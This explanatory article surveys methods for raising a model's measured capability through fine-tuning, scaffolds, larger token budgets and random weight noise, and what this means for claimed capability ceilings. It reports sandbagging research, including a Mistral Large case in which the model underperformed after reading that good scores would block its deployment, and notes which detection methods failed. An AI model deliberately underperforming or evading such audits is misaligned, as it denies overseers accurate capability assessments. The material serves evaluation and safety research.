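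The reason the score rose matters much less for a capability ceiling. Suppose Baobab's developer had claimed that it would score below 60% on the science questions. The original test supported that claim, but anyone who could train the model on one example could get a score of 60% or higher, even though Baobab was hiding nothing. The size of the rise matters because the team kept the best of several versions, which exaggerates small gains. A rise of two or three points could be luck, but a ten-point rise is harder to dismiss. The tic-tac-toe scores leave no doubt that the model could score higher on that test than it first did.

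Removing sandbagging is therefore easier than detecting it. A developer can train every model on a correct demonstration and record the higher score without finding out which models were holding back. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* recommends this for dangerous-capability evaluations in the short term. To detect sandbagging, an auditor must catch the sandbaggers without accusing honest models, and in these results a jump in the score was not enough to tell them apart.

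The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a summary for general readers, argues that detection is still worth working on because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways, which raising its test score does not fix. It also notes that outside testers often lack the access needed to train a model. Without that access, they have only the methods that did worst in the game.

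### How far the results carry over

The game used ten models, counting the practice round, and one blue team, which is too few to give reliable error rates. Both sandbaggers in the final round came from the same Llama model. The researchers tried fuzzing and several other methods only after they knew the answers, so it is hard to say whether a blind team would have interpreted the results correctly.

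Taylor and Bloom think using password locks could have biased the game in either direction. The red team trained Cedar and Oak to underperform automatically, while a real sandbagger would probably have to work out when and how to underperform, and might reveal this in its reasoning. But if password locks are unusually easy to undo, the result for single demonstrations may be too optimistic.

That method also requires a correct answer to show the model. All five tests had clear right answers, but much of the work people worry about does not have them. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* studies a setting in which a model looks for security flaws in code and withholds the ones that are hard to find. The overseer has no list of the flaws, so they cannot easily write the demonstration that would unlock the model.

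### Adjusting attention heads

In November 2026 Niyigaba and colleagues also tried their attention-head corrections on models that they had only told to underperform. They gave four models the same 400 exam questions twice, once with a prompt asking for correct answers and once with a prompt encouraging wrong ones. The weights stayed the same throughout. For each pair of attention heads, they measured how closely the outputs varied together from question to question, and they kept the strongest 25% of these links. They then sorted the heads into groups with many links among them and gave each head i the score

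Δᵢ = kᵢ(sandbagging) − kᵢ(honest),

where k is the number of links from the head to others in its own group, as a share of all the links it could have. Average k fell under sandbagging in all four models, whichever of four grouping methods the researchers used.

Switching off the small share of heads with the most negative scores recovered more accuracy than switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads, again in all sixteen combinations. Honest accuracy dropped by at most 1.25 points. The researchers then trained the corrections on a few correct answers. The table shows percent accuracy on a general-knowledge exam, with the better result where the study reports two kinds of fine-tuning.

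| Model | Told to underperform | Noise in the weights | Fine-tuning | Corrections to selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24 | 33 | 68 | 71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27 | 56 | 64 | 70 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47 | 46 | 62 | 64 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17 | 41 | 74 | 77 |

The corrections beat fine-tuning by only a few points, but they were much more consistent. On Qwen3-32B, the standard deviation between runs was 1.3 points for the corrections and 19 for full fine-tuning. An auditor who can do only one or two runs would be much less likely to get a misleadingly low score with the corrections.

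Niyigaba and colleagues do not claim that the weaker links cause sandbagging. They also did not test the method blind on a mixture of honest and sandbagging models, so the results are about recovering performance rather than detecting concealment. To choose the heads, they needed activations from the same model both when it was honest and when it was sandbagging. They could get both by changing the prompt, but an auditor might not have an honest run to compare if a model sandbags without being prompted to.

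## Scaffolding: higher scores from the same weights

Fine-tuning and the attention-head corrections change the computation inside a model. A scaffold controls only what text the model receives, what happens to its output, and how many times the model runs.

### One task, step by step

Suppose someone wants a model to repair a program that calculates loan repayments and goes wrong in leap years. A model only produces text, so on its own it could do no more than suggest a correction. A scaffold turns the text into actions:

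1. The scaffold sends the model the task and a list of tools, and asks for a plan. The model writes that it will find the code that handles dates, reproduce the error and then correct it.
2. The model writes a command to search the program's files. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the next prompt.
3. The model writes a correction. The scaffold runs the program's twelve tests, and one fails.
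4. The scaffold sends back the error message. The model notices that it forgot that 1900 was not a leap year, and its second correction passes all twelve tests.
5. Meanwhile the scaffold has run four other attempts from the beginning. Two of them also passed, so it asks the model to compare the three corrections and keeps the one the model prefers.

The same weights do better at step 4 because the prompt now contains an error message that was not available at the first try.

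Real scaffolds vary in how much of this they do. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, mostly uses two. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, before every action, one call to the model suggests a strategy, several more propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated action.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

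If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 10% and n = 10, this is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Twenty-two attempts bring it to 90%. A scaffold with a reliable checker can then return a successful attempt. A tester who allowed one attempt would report 10% for a model that anyone with the checker could bring to 65% with ten attempts.

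The formula needs the chance of success on a single task, but testers usually report an average over many. Suppose a model averages 10% because it always solves ten tasks in a hundred and never the other ninety. Ten attempts at each task still give 10%. If it instead solves half the tasks 20% of the time and the other half never, ten attempts give about 45%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the formula, applied to an average, gives an upper limit whenever success rates differ between tasks. It also finds that repeated attempts at the same problem are close to independent, so most of the shortfall comes from differences in difficulty. Attempts that share a long opening are more alike, which matters for scaffolds that restart from the middle of a failed attempt.

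The effect is large in practice. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 45 accounting tasks, with eight attempts at each. The best model passed 69% of its attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have passed all eight attempts on only two or three tasks. It passed all eight on 20 tasks, so all its failures were on the other 25, where further attempts would help less than the formula predicts.

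The checker can also be wrong. A program's tests cover only some of the possible inputs, so an incorrect program may pass them. Let c be the chance that an attempt is correct and passes, and f the chance that it is incorrect and passes. A scaffold that keeps trying until something passes returns a correct answer with probability c / (c + f), however long it runs. With c = 10% and f = 5%, that is 67%.

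*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this on short programming problems by rechecking accepted programs with a much larger set of tests. Weaker models produced more incorrect programs that passed the original tests. In many cases, no number of attempts would have brought a weak model up to GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt. Proof checkers avoid this problem because they accept only valid proofs. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated attempts, points out that software tests can also reject correct programs.

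Without a checker, a scaffold can take a vote among the attempts, but this may make the result worse. If a model gives the right answer 10% of the time and its most common wrong answer 30% of the time, a vote among a thousand attempts will almost certainly produce the wrong one. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) finds a persistent gap in ten leading models between producing right answers and recognising them.

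Repeated attempts therefore probably raise some ceilings more than others. An attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked, but a novice with ten different recipes for a nerve agent has no easy way to find the correct one.

### METR's measurements on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In March 2024 METR published an early estimate of how much outsiders could improve a finished model. METR collected 195 tasks, such as repairing a faulty server, building a simple web service and answering questions by browsing the web. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens (words or word fragments) per task.

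| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 before post-training, simple scaffold | 5 ± 2% |
| GPT-4 as released in June 2023, simple scaffold | 30 ± 6% |
| The same release with better tools and prompts, choosing among eight possible actions at every step | 38 ± 6% |

The first rise came from changes to the weights, because post-training is further training that a developer gives a model before release. This rise was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in the most elaborate agent. The second rise, from METR's own work, was not statistically significant. Part of it also came from changes to weights, because the rater that chose among the eight actions was a copy of GPT-4 fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings.

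METR tentatively concluded that an agent is hard to improve dramatically once its developer has trained it well for this kind of work. It is easier to make an agent worse; for example, two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than the simple scaffold when using the same model.

The estimates could be too high or too low. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the untrained GPT-4, so 5% may be too low. It also left many known techniques untried and had no direct access to the weights. The models are now several generations old, and later studies have isolated the scaffold's effect better.

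### Changing only the scaffold

In February 2026 METR found no significant difference in time horizon between its own scaffolds and two commercial ones that many programmers use, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR resampled its results at random many times and counted how often each scaffold came out ahead. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's ReAct scaffold, a simple loop, in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold in 14.5%.

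The commercial scaffolds may have been at a disadvantage because their makers designed them for users who check in on the work. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering more help, although no user was present to respond.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?* ("harness" is another word for scaffold), Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three scaffolds, then reran the same combinations unchanged, a control that most comparisons lack. On 45 hard software repairs, the median rerun changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks. Changing the scaffold also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38 of the 45 tasks in every scaffold, including one whose only tool was a command line.

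Forty-five tasks are too few to rule out a moderate effect, since a real difference of 13 points would show up only about half the time. On a larger set of about 445 tasks, the data could rule out differences of more than five points in eight of twelve comparisons.

Other studies also found that the scaffold often affects token use and consistency more than success. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that scaffolds differed by up to eight points in success rate but up to fortyfold in tokens per solved task. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), three models attempted 36 AI research tasks in three scaffolds. Each model's best result from three runs hardly depended on the scaffold, although its average result varied more.

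A scaffold can make a large difference when it removes a specific obstacle. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to 20,480 tokens of text at a time, which long tasks soon filled. The model solved 43 of 169 tasks with a scaffold that kept the whole conversation, and 72 with one that shortened the output of earlier tool calls and intervened when the model stalled or repeated itself. In Liu and Han's larger set, the scaffold OpenCode scored eight to nine points below the others with one Qwen model, probably because it did not prompt the model to continue when an answer reached the length limit. With a DeepSeek model on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points above the minimal scaffold.

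*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports the largest difference in these comparisons. It tested five models on questions that require browsing, reading files and running code. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in a simple loop and 84% in a scaffold that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. GPT-5.5's score varied by only six points.

The 28-point gap for Opus excludes runs affected by a fault in Anthropic's interface, and counting those runs as failures halves the gap. The simple loop also had a different web tool and no text editor. A third scaffold, with the same tools as the planner–actor–rater version but a simpler structure, helped Opus about as much, so the tools may explain much of the gain. Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which might have done some of the planning that the scaffolds added.

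In its guidelines for testers, METR distinguishes "spurious" failures, which have an easy general fix, from "real" ones, which have no obvious fix. Spurious failures include a bug that cuts off the instructions and a habit of submitting answers unchecked with plenty of tokens left. Misunderstanding a difficult technical concept counts as a real failure. This distinction helps explain the mixed results, because a model whose scaffold already avoids spurious failures has less to gain from a different scaffold. But even a real failure is only weak evidence of a ceiling, because a better scaffold may later fix it.

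### Letting the model work for longer

A tester can also keep the scaffold the same and let the model use more tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models this way at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They let each model answer a task repeatedly and counted the task as solved if any answer was right. The table shows the average gain from exceeding the largest token budget testers commonly use.

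| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench, command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software repairs | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench, medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

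The mathematics figure is rough because it comes from only twelve problems and varied widely between models. The gains on the two software tests were small partly because the budgets were already large. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raises software performance by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within a small budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an attack.

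AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security firm Irregular, reports that agents solved about 8% of the hacking tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and AISI notes that this required no particular technical skill from the operator.

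The effect on time horizon is just as large. AISI estimates that the best recent models can complete hacking tasks of about two hours 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of about fourteen hours with 50 million. A developer who tested only at the lower budget could set a ceiling of four hours, which the same weights would exceed by a factor of more than three at the higher budget. Software engineering may be less sensitive to token budget. When METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code, its time horizon barely changed.

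Larger budgets bring diminishing returns. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate on its hacking tasks. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The systems kept improving, but after a point each tenfold increase added less than the one before. Even if each tenfold increase kept adding the same amount, three more such gains would require a thousand times the budget. A capability ceiling for an attacker with $1,000 can therefore hold even if a larger budget would still raise the success rate, but it would need revising as tokens become cheaper.

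A flattened curve is better evidence of a limit than one still rising, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that their curve might rise again with a different scaffold.

### Which tools count as part of the model's ability

A calculator is a fair tool in a test of hacking but not in a test of arithmetic, where it supplies the answer. Greenblatt and colleagues excluded a French–English dictionary from the prompt in their translation example for the same reason. The problem is bigger for scaffolds than for prompts, because a tool can be any piece of software. A small language model connected to a chess engine could beat every human player by passing moves between the opponent and the engine.

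In the extreme case, a scaffold can call a stronger model. If this is permitted, the scaffold can forward the task to the stronger model and return its reply. The maximum over permitted configurations c of s(w, c), the success rate of weights w in configuration c, is then at least the stronger model's own score for any w, so even an untrained model could exceed a ceiling set below that score.

In 71% of attempts with web access, Liu and Han's DeepSeek and Qwen agents downloaded the published fix for the program they were supposed to repair. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. That was the right way to test whether the models could repair software, but not to estimate what a user with a web connection could achieve. A user's own bug will seldom have a published fix, though.

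A checker's feedback can also supply part of the capability. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers to Humanity's Last Exam. Scores rose by 9.3 points when the models were not told whether an answer was right, and by 25.2 points when they were. Someone with a real expert question would have no answer key to provide this feedback, but someone writing code or breaking into a computer system can get similar feedback from the computer.

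The right list of tools depends on what the ceiling is for. A developer worried about misuse should permit whatever an attacker could easily get, including public software and other public models, and then ask what this model adds. To check, the developer can run the same scaffold with a much weaker model. If the score hardly falls, most of it is due to the tools.

A usable statement of a ceiling might be that the model "solves fewer than 20% of these tasks in ten attempts of 50 million tokens each, with a command line and a checker that reports success, but without web access or other models." If someone later reaches 20% by adding web access, the original claim can still be true, because it did not cover users with a web connection.

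### Why secret weights still leave scaffolds

A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can prevent outsiders from fine-tuning them. It has much less control over scaffolds, because customers can write their own and run them on their own computers, sending the developer only a series of prompts. In the earlier invented example, keeping the weights private stops outsiders from reaching the 80% score, which needed fine-tuning, but they can still reach 45% with the best prompt and scaffold.

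Outsiders can recover even the 80% if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. METR and the chess experimenters both fine-tuned OpenAI's models this way without having the weights.

METR's guidelines make the same distinction, noting that strong protection against theft removes the worry about fine-tuning, but that it is still hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompts and tools could achieve, especially when many users are trying different approaches. A developer can limit how much each customer spends, but each of AISI's hacking runs under the 50-million-token cap cost less than $60, so the spending limit would have to be very low to prevent them. The developer can also retest the model as scaffolds improve. Except where a limit follows from the architecture, the accuracy of the developer's ceiling depends on its testers finding scaffolds at least as good as the ones its customers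 will write.

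## Random changes to the weights that improve performance

Fine-tuning calculates which way to adjust each weight. A much cruder method is to add a small random number to every weight and check whether the score goes up. In *Neural Thickets* (March 2026), Gan and Isola found that this often works on pretrained language models, though researchers had long assumed it was hopeless for large networks.

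### Solution density

Gan and Isola call the chance that such a change helps the solution density. Let w be the weights and s(w) the model's score on a task, with the prompt and scaffold held fixed. Let ε be a list of random numbers, one per weight, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The solution density for a margin m is

δ(m) = P[ s(w + ε) ≥ s(w) + m ].

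If 30 out of 1,000 noisy copies of a model beat the original by at least five points, the density for a margin of five points is about 3%. This density depends on the task, the margin and the size of the noise, which was σ = 0.005 in these measurements.

The density rose steadily with model size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. Gan and Isola made 500 noisy copies of each model and counted those that scored at least as well as the original. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the share rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%. These shares include copies that tied with the original, but the density also rose with model size when copies had to beat the original by a set margin.

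The improved copies were mostly specialists. Gan and Isola ranked 500 copies on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story ordering and chemistry, and calculated

D = 1 − (average correlation between the rankings on two different tasks).

D is 0 if the same copies do best on every task and 1 if a copy's performance on one task is, on average, unrelated to its performance on another. D also rose with model size. A noisy copy that does badly at mathematics may therefore still be better than the original at chemistry, so a tester would have to repeat the search for each skill.

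Gan and Isola ran a toy experiment that suggests where the specialists come from. They trained a small network to continue several kinds of curve, such as waves and straight lines. Adding noise to its weights produced copies that favoured different kinds of curve, and some continued a given straight line better than the original did. Noise did not help an untrained network, or one trained only on straight lines, which already continued them almost perfectly.

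### Picking the best copies and letting them vote

To turn this into a practical method, Gan and Isola used a procedure they call RandOpt:

1. Make 5,000 noisy copies of the model, with σ set to 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
2. Score each copy on 200 training questions.
3. Keep the 50 best.
4. Put each new question to all 50 and return the most common answer.

On Countdown, RandOpt raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score from 65% to 85% and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 11% to 64%. Two standard reinforcement-learning methods with the same training compute raised the OLMo model's score only to 69%. But the trained models answered each question once, while RandOpt chose each answer using 50 votes. With voting, the trained models reached about 79%.

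Much of the gain depends on having changed copies of the model vote on answers. The original 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model scored 58.8% on GSM8K. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* that 50 changed copies voting together scored 76.4%, but the best copy alone scored 67.9%. Fine-tuning the original on the group's answers produced a single model that scored 74.9%.

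Some of the improvement came only from formatting. The prompt included an instruction to put the final answer after a marker, and a strict checker rejected correct answers that appeared anywhere else. Gan and Isola examined the three-billion-weight Qwen model's answers to 1,319 GSM8K questions. RandOpt got 86.7% of them right, including 19.0% where the original model had found the right number but formatted it wrongly, and 12.3% where the original had the wrong number. Formatting therefore accounts for about three-fifths of the gain under the strict checker. A large part of the gain from reinforcement learning also came from formatting.

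RandOpt would still break a ceiling on the test score by fixing the formatting of answers. That fix matters much less for a ceiling on what a person could do with the model, because a person can read a correct answer wherever it appears in the output.

### Similar gains without changing the weights

Gan and Isola concluded that the neighborhood of a large model's weights is dense with task specialists. In October, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, showed that the gains from RandOpt do not require such specialists. They first added noise to only one of the model's layers, which recovered much of the gain. Then they left all the weights alone and changed only the scores that the model gives to each possible next token:

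ℓᵢ = ℓ + σεᵢ.

Here ℓ is the model's list of scores and εᵢ is a list of random numbers, one per token in the vocabulary. Each variant i uses the same εᵢ for every step and every question, so it might always slightly raise the score of "so" and lower that of "therefore". Dufour and colleagues then selected the 50 best variants and took a vote, as in RandOpt.

They compared the two methods on 28 combinations of model and task, using Gan and Isola's code and the same number of draws. The methods did not differ significantly on 22 of these. Of the other six, shifting the scores was better on three and worse on three. The table gives some of the results in percent, along with those of a simple vote among 50 ordinary random answers from the original model, with no selection.

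| Model and task | Original | Noise in the weights | Shifted scores | Simple vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, Countdown | 66.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B, GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.6 | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B, programming | 62.8 | 73.2 | 72.6 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 12.5 | 33.2 | 40.4 | 24.9 |

For the stronger model, a simple vote produced most of the gain. Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8% for this kind of vote on the first task, which made RandOpt look much better by comparison. For the weaker model, both voting and selection helped.

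Higher scores did not always mean more skill. On a task of sorting chemical reactions into ten classes, both methods raised the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model's score from 6.3% to 31.9%, which is exactly what a model would score by always naming the most common class.

Choosing the altered copy of a model that scores highest also favors copies that scored well by luck. When Dufour and colleagues added noise to the OLMo model's weights, the best single copy gained 11 points on the Countdown questions used to choose it but only 2.4 on new ones.

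Shifting the scores counts as changing the sampling rule, and voting counts as a simple scaffold, so a ceiling for fixed weights should already cover both. Someone could therefore get most of RandOpt's gains on these tasks without changing the weights, so those gains are weak evidence about what nearby weights can do.

The density measurements are harder to dismiss. Dufour and colleagues argue that small noise in the weights acts mainly by shifting the output scores. At σ = 0.001, a linear approximation of those shifts predicted 90% of the cases where noise changed the OLMo model's preferred token. At σ = 0.004 it predicted 47%, and at 0.006 only 25%. Gan and Isola measured density at 0.005, where the approximation is poor. They also found the highest densities in models of up to 32 billion weights, while Dufour and colleagues' language experiments used models of at most seven billion. Dufour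 and colleagues accept that useful structure may exist near the weights and claim only that these gains do not depend on it.

### A repeat on 18 models

In November, Gröger, Wen and Brbić repeated the random search as a side experiment in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (2026), their paper on what fine-tuning changes. They made 300 noisy copies of a model at each of several noise sizes, picked the 20 that did best on 32 questions, and tested those on 64 new ones. A copy counted as improved if it still wrote fluently and beat the original model by at least ten points on the new questions. They did not combine the copies' answers by vote, so this is a better test of whether individual copies improve.

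On GSM8K, the search found improved copies of 12 of the 18 models. On average, 20% of the rescored copies qualified, but the share was 87% for Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3.5-9B and at most 3% for ten others. Four of the 12 successes are among those ten and could be luck, since a ten-point gain on 64 questions takes only seven more correct answers.

The share was 25% for Qwen2.5-7B, well below the share for the smaller model in the same family, and 12% for a model with 27 billion weights. It therefore did not consistently grow with size, perhaps partly because stronger models have less room to gain ten points. The shares describe only the best 20 of the 300 copies, so they are not densities.

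Gröger and colleagues also searched for copies that were better at nine other behaviours, such as answering in French, repeating only the last word of the input or applying a letter cipher. The search succeeded for only 12 of the 162 combinations of model and behaviour. It did better on behaviours that survive large changes to a trained adjustment, which suggests that a random draw succeeds when a large enough range of weights produces the behaviour.

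### Noise as a test for sandbagging

Before this work, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) proposed using noise to catch models that underperform on purpose, in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. They reasoned that noise should almost never substantially improve a model that is already performing as well as it can, but might disrupt whatever makes a sandbagging model underperform. The AI Security Institute later tried this method, which it called fuzzing, on the models from its auditing game.

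Tice and colleagues raised the noise level σ from 0 to 0.01 in a hundred steps and repeated this five times with fresh noise. For honest models, the ratio of the best score to the score without noise averaged between 1.00 and 1.14, depending on the model and test. For models that they had told to underperform or locked with a password, the average was between 1.18 and 10.3. A classifier given only this ratio was right 96% of the time on models it had not been trained on.

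In the most realistic test, Mistral Large was solving arithmetic problems when it came across a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well. It was not instructed to underperform, but it solved only 66.6% of the 30 problems. Two copies with random noise added to their weights solved all 30, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the note.

Gan and Isola's results cast doubt on the premise that large gains from random noise indicate sandbagging, because they found such gains in models that nobody had reason to think were sandbagging. One was the OLMo-3-7B base model, whose training data and methods are public and include nothing meant to hide its abilities. Cendra and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen model on Countdown. For each size, the best of 200 noisy copies scored about twice as well as the original on the questions used to choose it. Tice and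 colleagues found smaller proportional gains in more than half of their sandbagging cases.

Testing the chosen copy on new questions would remove some of these false alarms. The 1.5-billion-weight model's score on Countdown appeared to rise from 10.7% to 22.6%, but on new questions it rose only from 12.2% to 14.0%. A ratio also makes small gains look large when the original score is low.

The Institute's own results with fuzzing suggested that even a real gain would not show that a model was sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* notes that the method also takes a lot of compute when each test is a long task, because it requires many noise levels and random draws. Adding noise is still useful for finding a higher score when nobody can supply good demonstrations.

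### What 5,000 failures would show

Suppose a developer claims that a model cannot exceed some score, makes 5,000 noisy copies, and finds that none of them does. If the density of copies above the ceiling is δ, the chance of this result is (1 − δ)^5000. Setting it to 5% gives

δ = 1 − 0.05^(1/5000) ≈ 0.0006.

The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the density is below about 0.06%, or one copy in 1,700. This conclusion is sound for random noise of that size on that task, but it does not limit what someone could find with a less random search.

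Even a little guidance makes the search much more effective. *Modular Norm RandOpt* (Yoshihara and Hamade, 2026) compared random search with evolution strategies, a method that repeatedly tries several noisy copies of the model and moves the weights towards the better ones. Each method had a budget of 3,000 copies and had to return a single model. On Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B started at 12.4%. The best random copy reached 16.2%, and evolution strategies reached 35.7%. On GSM8K, random search reached 64.4% and evolution strategies reached 73.1%.

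Cendra and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next change to try. With 200 attempts, it matched or beat 1,000 random draws in most settings. One run on the three-billion-weight Qwen model found a copy that scored 34.5% on Countdown, against 15.5% for the original. Random sampling never found one as good, and later runs of Bayesian optimisation did not find it again, so either method could easily miss such a copy.

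Training with gradients, which measure how the score responds to a small change in each weight, can improve a model even when adding random noise to the weights does not. None of Gan and Isola's 500 noisy copies of the smallest Qwen model matched the original on GSM8K at σ = 0.005, yet reinforcement learning raised the original's score from 39.9% to 48.4%. Gröger and colleagues' random search found no copy of any model that was better at repeating the last word of the input, but a short training run on 400 examples raised the models' average score to 85%.

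An invented example shows why the gap can be so large. Suppose a model gains a skill as soon as its weights move by 0.05 in one particular direction, whatever else changes. Noise with σ = 0.005 typically moves the weights by only about 0.005 in that direction, because the rest of the movement is spread over billions of other directions. Reaching 0.05 would take a ten-standard-deviation draw, which has a probability of about one in 10²³. Gradient descent could get there in a few steps if the gradient pointed in the right direction.

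### How far the noise moves the weights

Noise of 0.005 per weight sounds small. The usual way to measure the total change is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For a model with n weights, this comes to about σ√n, as Cendra and colleagues note when they match the size of their own changes to RandOpt's. With seven billion weights,

0.005 × √7,000,000,000 ≈ 418.

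The noisy copy would be about 0.03 away from the original if distance is measured by the largest change to any single weight, but 418 away by another measure.

Almost every draw lands very close to this distance of 418, so random sampling hardly tests nearer weights. In the invented case, the skill was only 0.05 away, less than 1/8,000 of that distance. The same noise also moves larger models farther, by about 112 for a model with 0.5 billion weights and about 894 for one with 32 billion, so Gan and Isola's density figures compare neighborhoods of very different Euclidean sizes.

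Euclidean distance also treats all weights alike, although some parts of a model are much more sensitive than others. Yoshihara and Hamade scaled the noise according to each part's role and sensitivity, then selected copies and took a vote as before. With this scaling, 100 copies did at least as well as 300 with ordinary noise on Countdown, and 25 did better than 300 on GSM8K. Good copies were only slightly more common on GSM8K, and fewer were needed mainly because their correct answers combined better in the vote.

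Some changes to the weights even alter the distance between two models without altering either model's outputs. A developer who wants a ceiling to cover "nearby weights" must therefore first choose how to measure distance. For the seven-billion-weight model, a ceiling covering every set of weights within a Euclidean distance of 1 would exclude almost all of the noisy copies. It would still have to cover the invented skill at a distance of 0.05, which 5,000 random draws would almost certainly miss.

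## Telling a hidden capability from one that training adds

In most of the cases so far, someone changed a model's weights and the changed model did better than the original. Someone who claimed that the original could not do a task can reasonably reply that the changed model is a different model, so its success does not refute the claim. Similarly, a woman who learns Portuguese in March does not disprove a statement from January that she could not speak it.

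The reply is hard to dismiss because no sharp line separates fine-tuning from training in general. Both adjust a set of weights to fit examples, and even training from scratch starts with weights, set to random numbers. If a trained model's success always showed that its starting weights had the capability, those random weights would have every capability that anyone could ever train into them. Somewhere between an hour of training on one graphics processor and a full training run, the capability must count as something the training added.

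Hidden capabilities are easy to identify in password-locked models, because the password shows that the skill was there before Greenblatt and colleagues tried to unlock it. Ordinary models have no password, so researchers have tried to measure how much of a fine-tuned model's success comes from the fine-tuning.

### Excess description length

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* proposes a measure in bits, based on the loss, which is the standard measure of how badly a model predicts. If the model assigns probability p to the correct answer, its loss is −log₂ p bits. A probability of 1/16 gives a loss of 4 bits, and 87% gives 0.2 bits.

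Suppose a model trains on n examples, one at a time. Let ℓᵢ be its loss on example i just before it trains on that example, and let L be the finished model's average loss on new examples from the same source. The excess description length is

EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L).

The name comes from data compression. Suppose two people have identical copies of the model and the same list of questions, but only one has the answers. She sends the answers one by one in a code based on the model's current predictions, so an expected answer takes few bits and a surprising one takes many. After each answer, both train their copies on it. The ℓᵢ add up to the length of the message. The finished model would still need nL bits to encode n new answers, and the difference is what the model learned from the message about questions of this kind.

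In one invented run of ten examples, the loss falls from 4 bits to 0.2 after a single example and stays there. In a second invented run of the same length, the loss falls evenly from 4 bits on the first example to 0.4 on the tenth, and the finished model's loss on new examples is also 0.4.

Sudden run: (4.0 − 0.2) + 9 × (0.2 − 0.2) = 3.8 bits

Gradual run: 3.6 + 3.2 + 2.8 + … + 0.4 + 0 = 18 bits

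The two models had indistinguishable losses before training and both predict well afterwards, but the second took in almost five times as much information. The two runs also differ in how EDL per example changes with the amount of training. The table shows EDL per example if training stopped early, using the loss on the next example as L.

| Training stops after | Sudden run (bits per example) | Gradual run (bits per example) |
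|---|---|---|
| 1 example | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| 5 examples | 0.76 | 1.2 |
| 10 examples | 0.38 | 1.8 |

The paper treats a figure that falls from the start as the sign of elicitation, where the examples only show the model which of its skills to use. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example can show which kind of reply the user wants. A figure that rises for a while is the sign of teaching, because a skill with many parts may become useful only once the model has seen most of them. If a task draws on 50 separate facts and each example shows one at random, the model needs about 225 examples on average to see them all.

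The measure does not count memorisation. A model that memorises thousands of random answers gets no better at new questions, so the expected EDL is zero however long the training lasted. The measure also gives little weight to rare inputs. A rule that saves one bit on 1% of questions improves the average loss by only 0.01 bits, so a dangerous skill that matters on few inputs would barely change the result. Learning the answer format causes an early burst that can obscure the pattern, so the paper recommends scoring only the answer itself. The result also depends on the training method, so a different learning rate can give a different figure for the same model and data.

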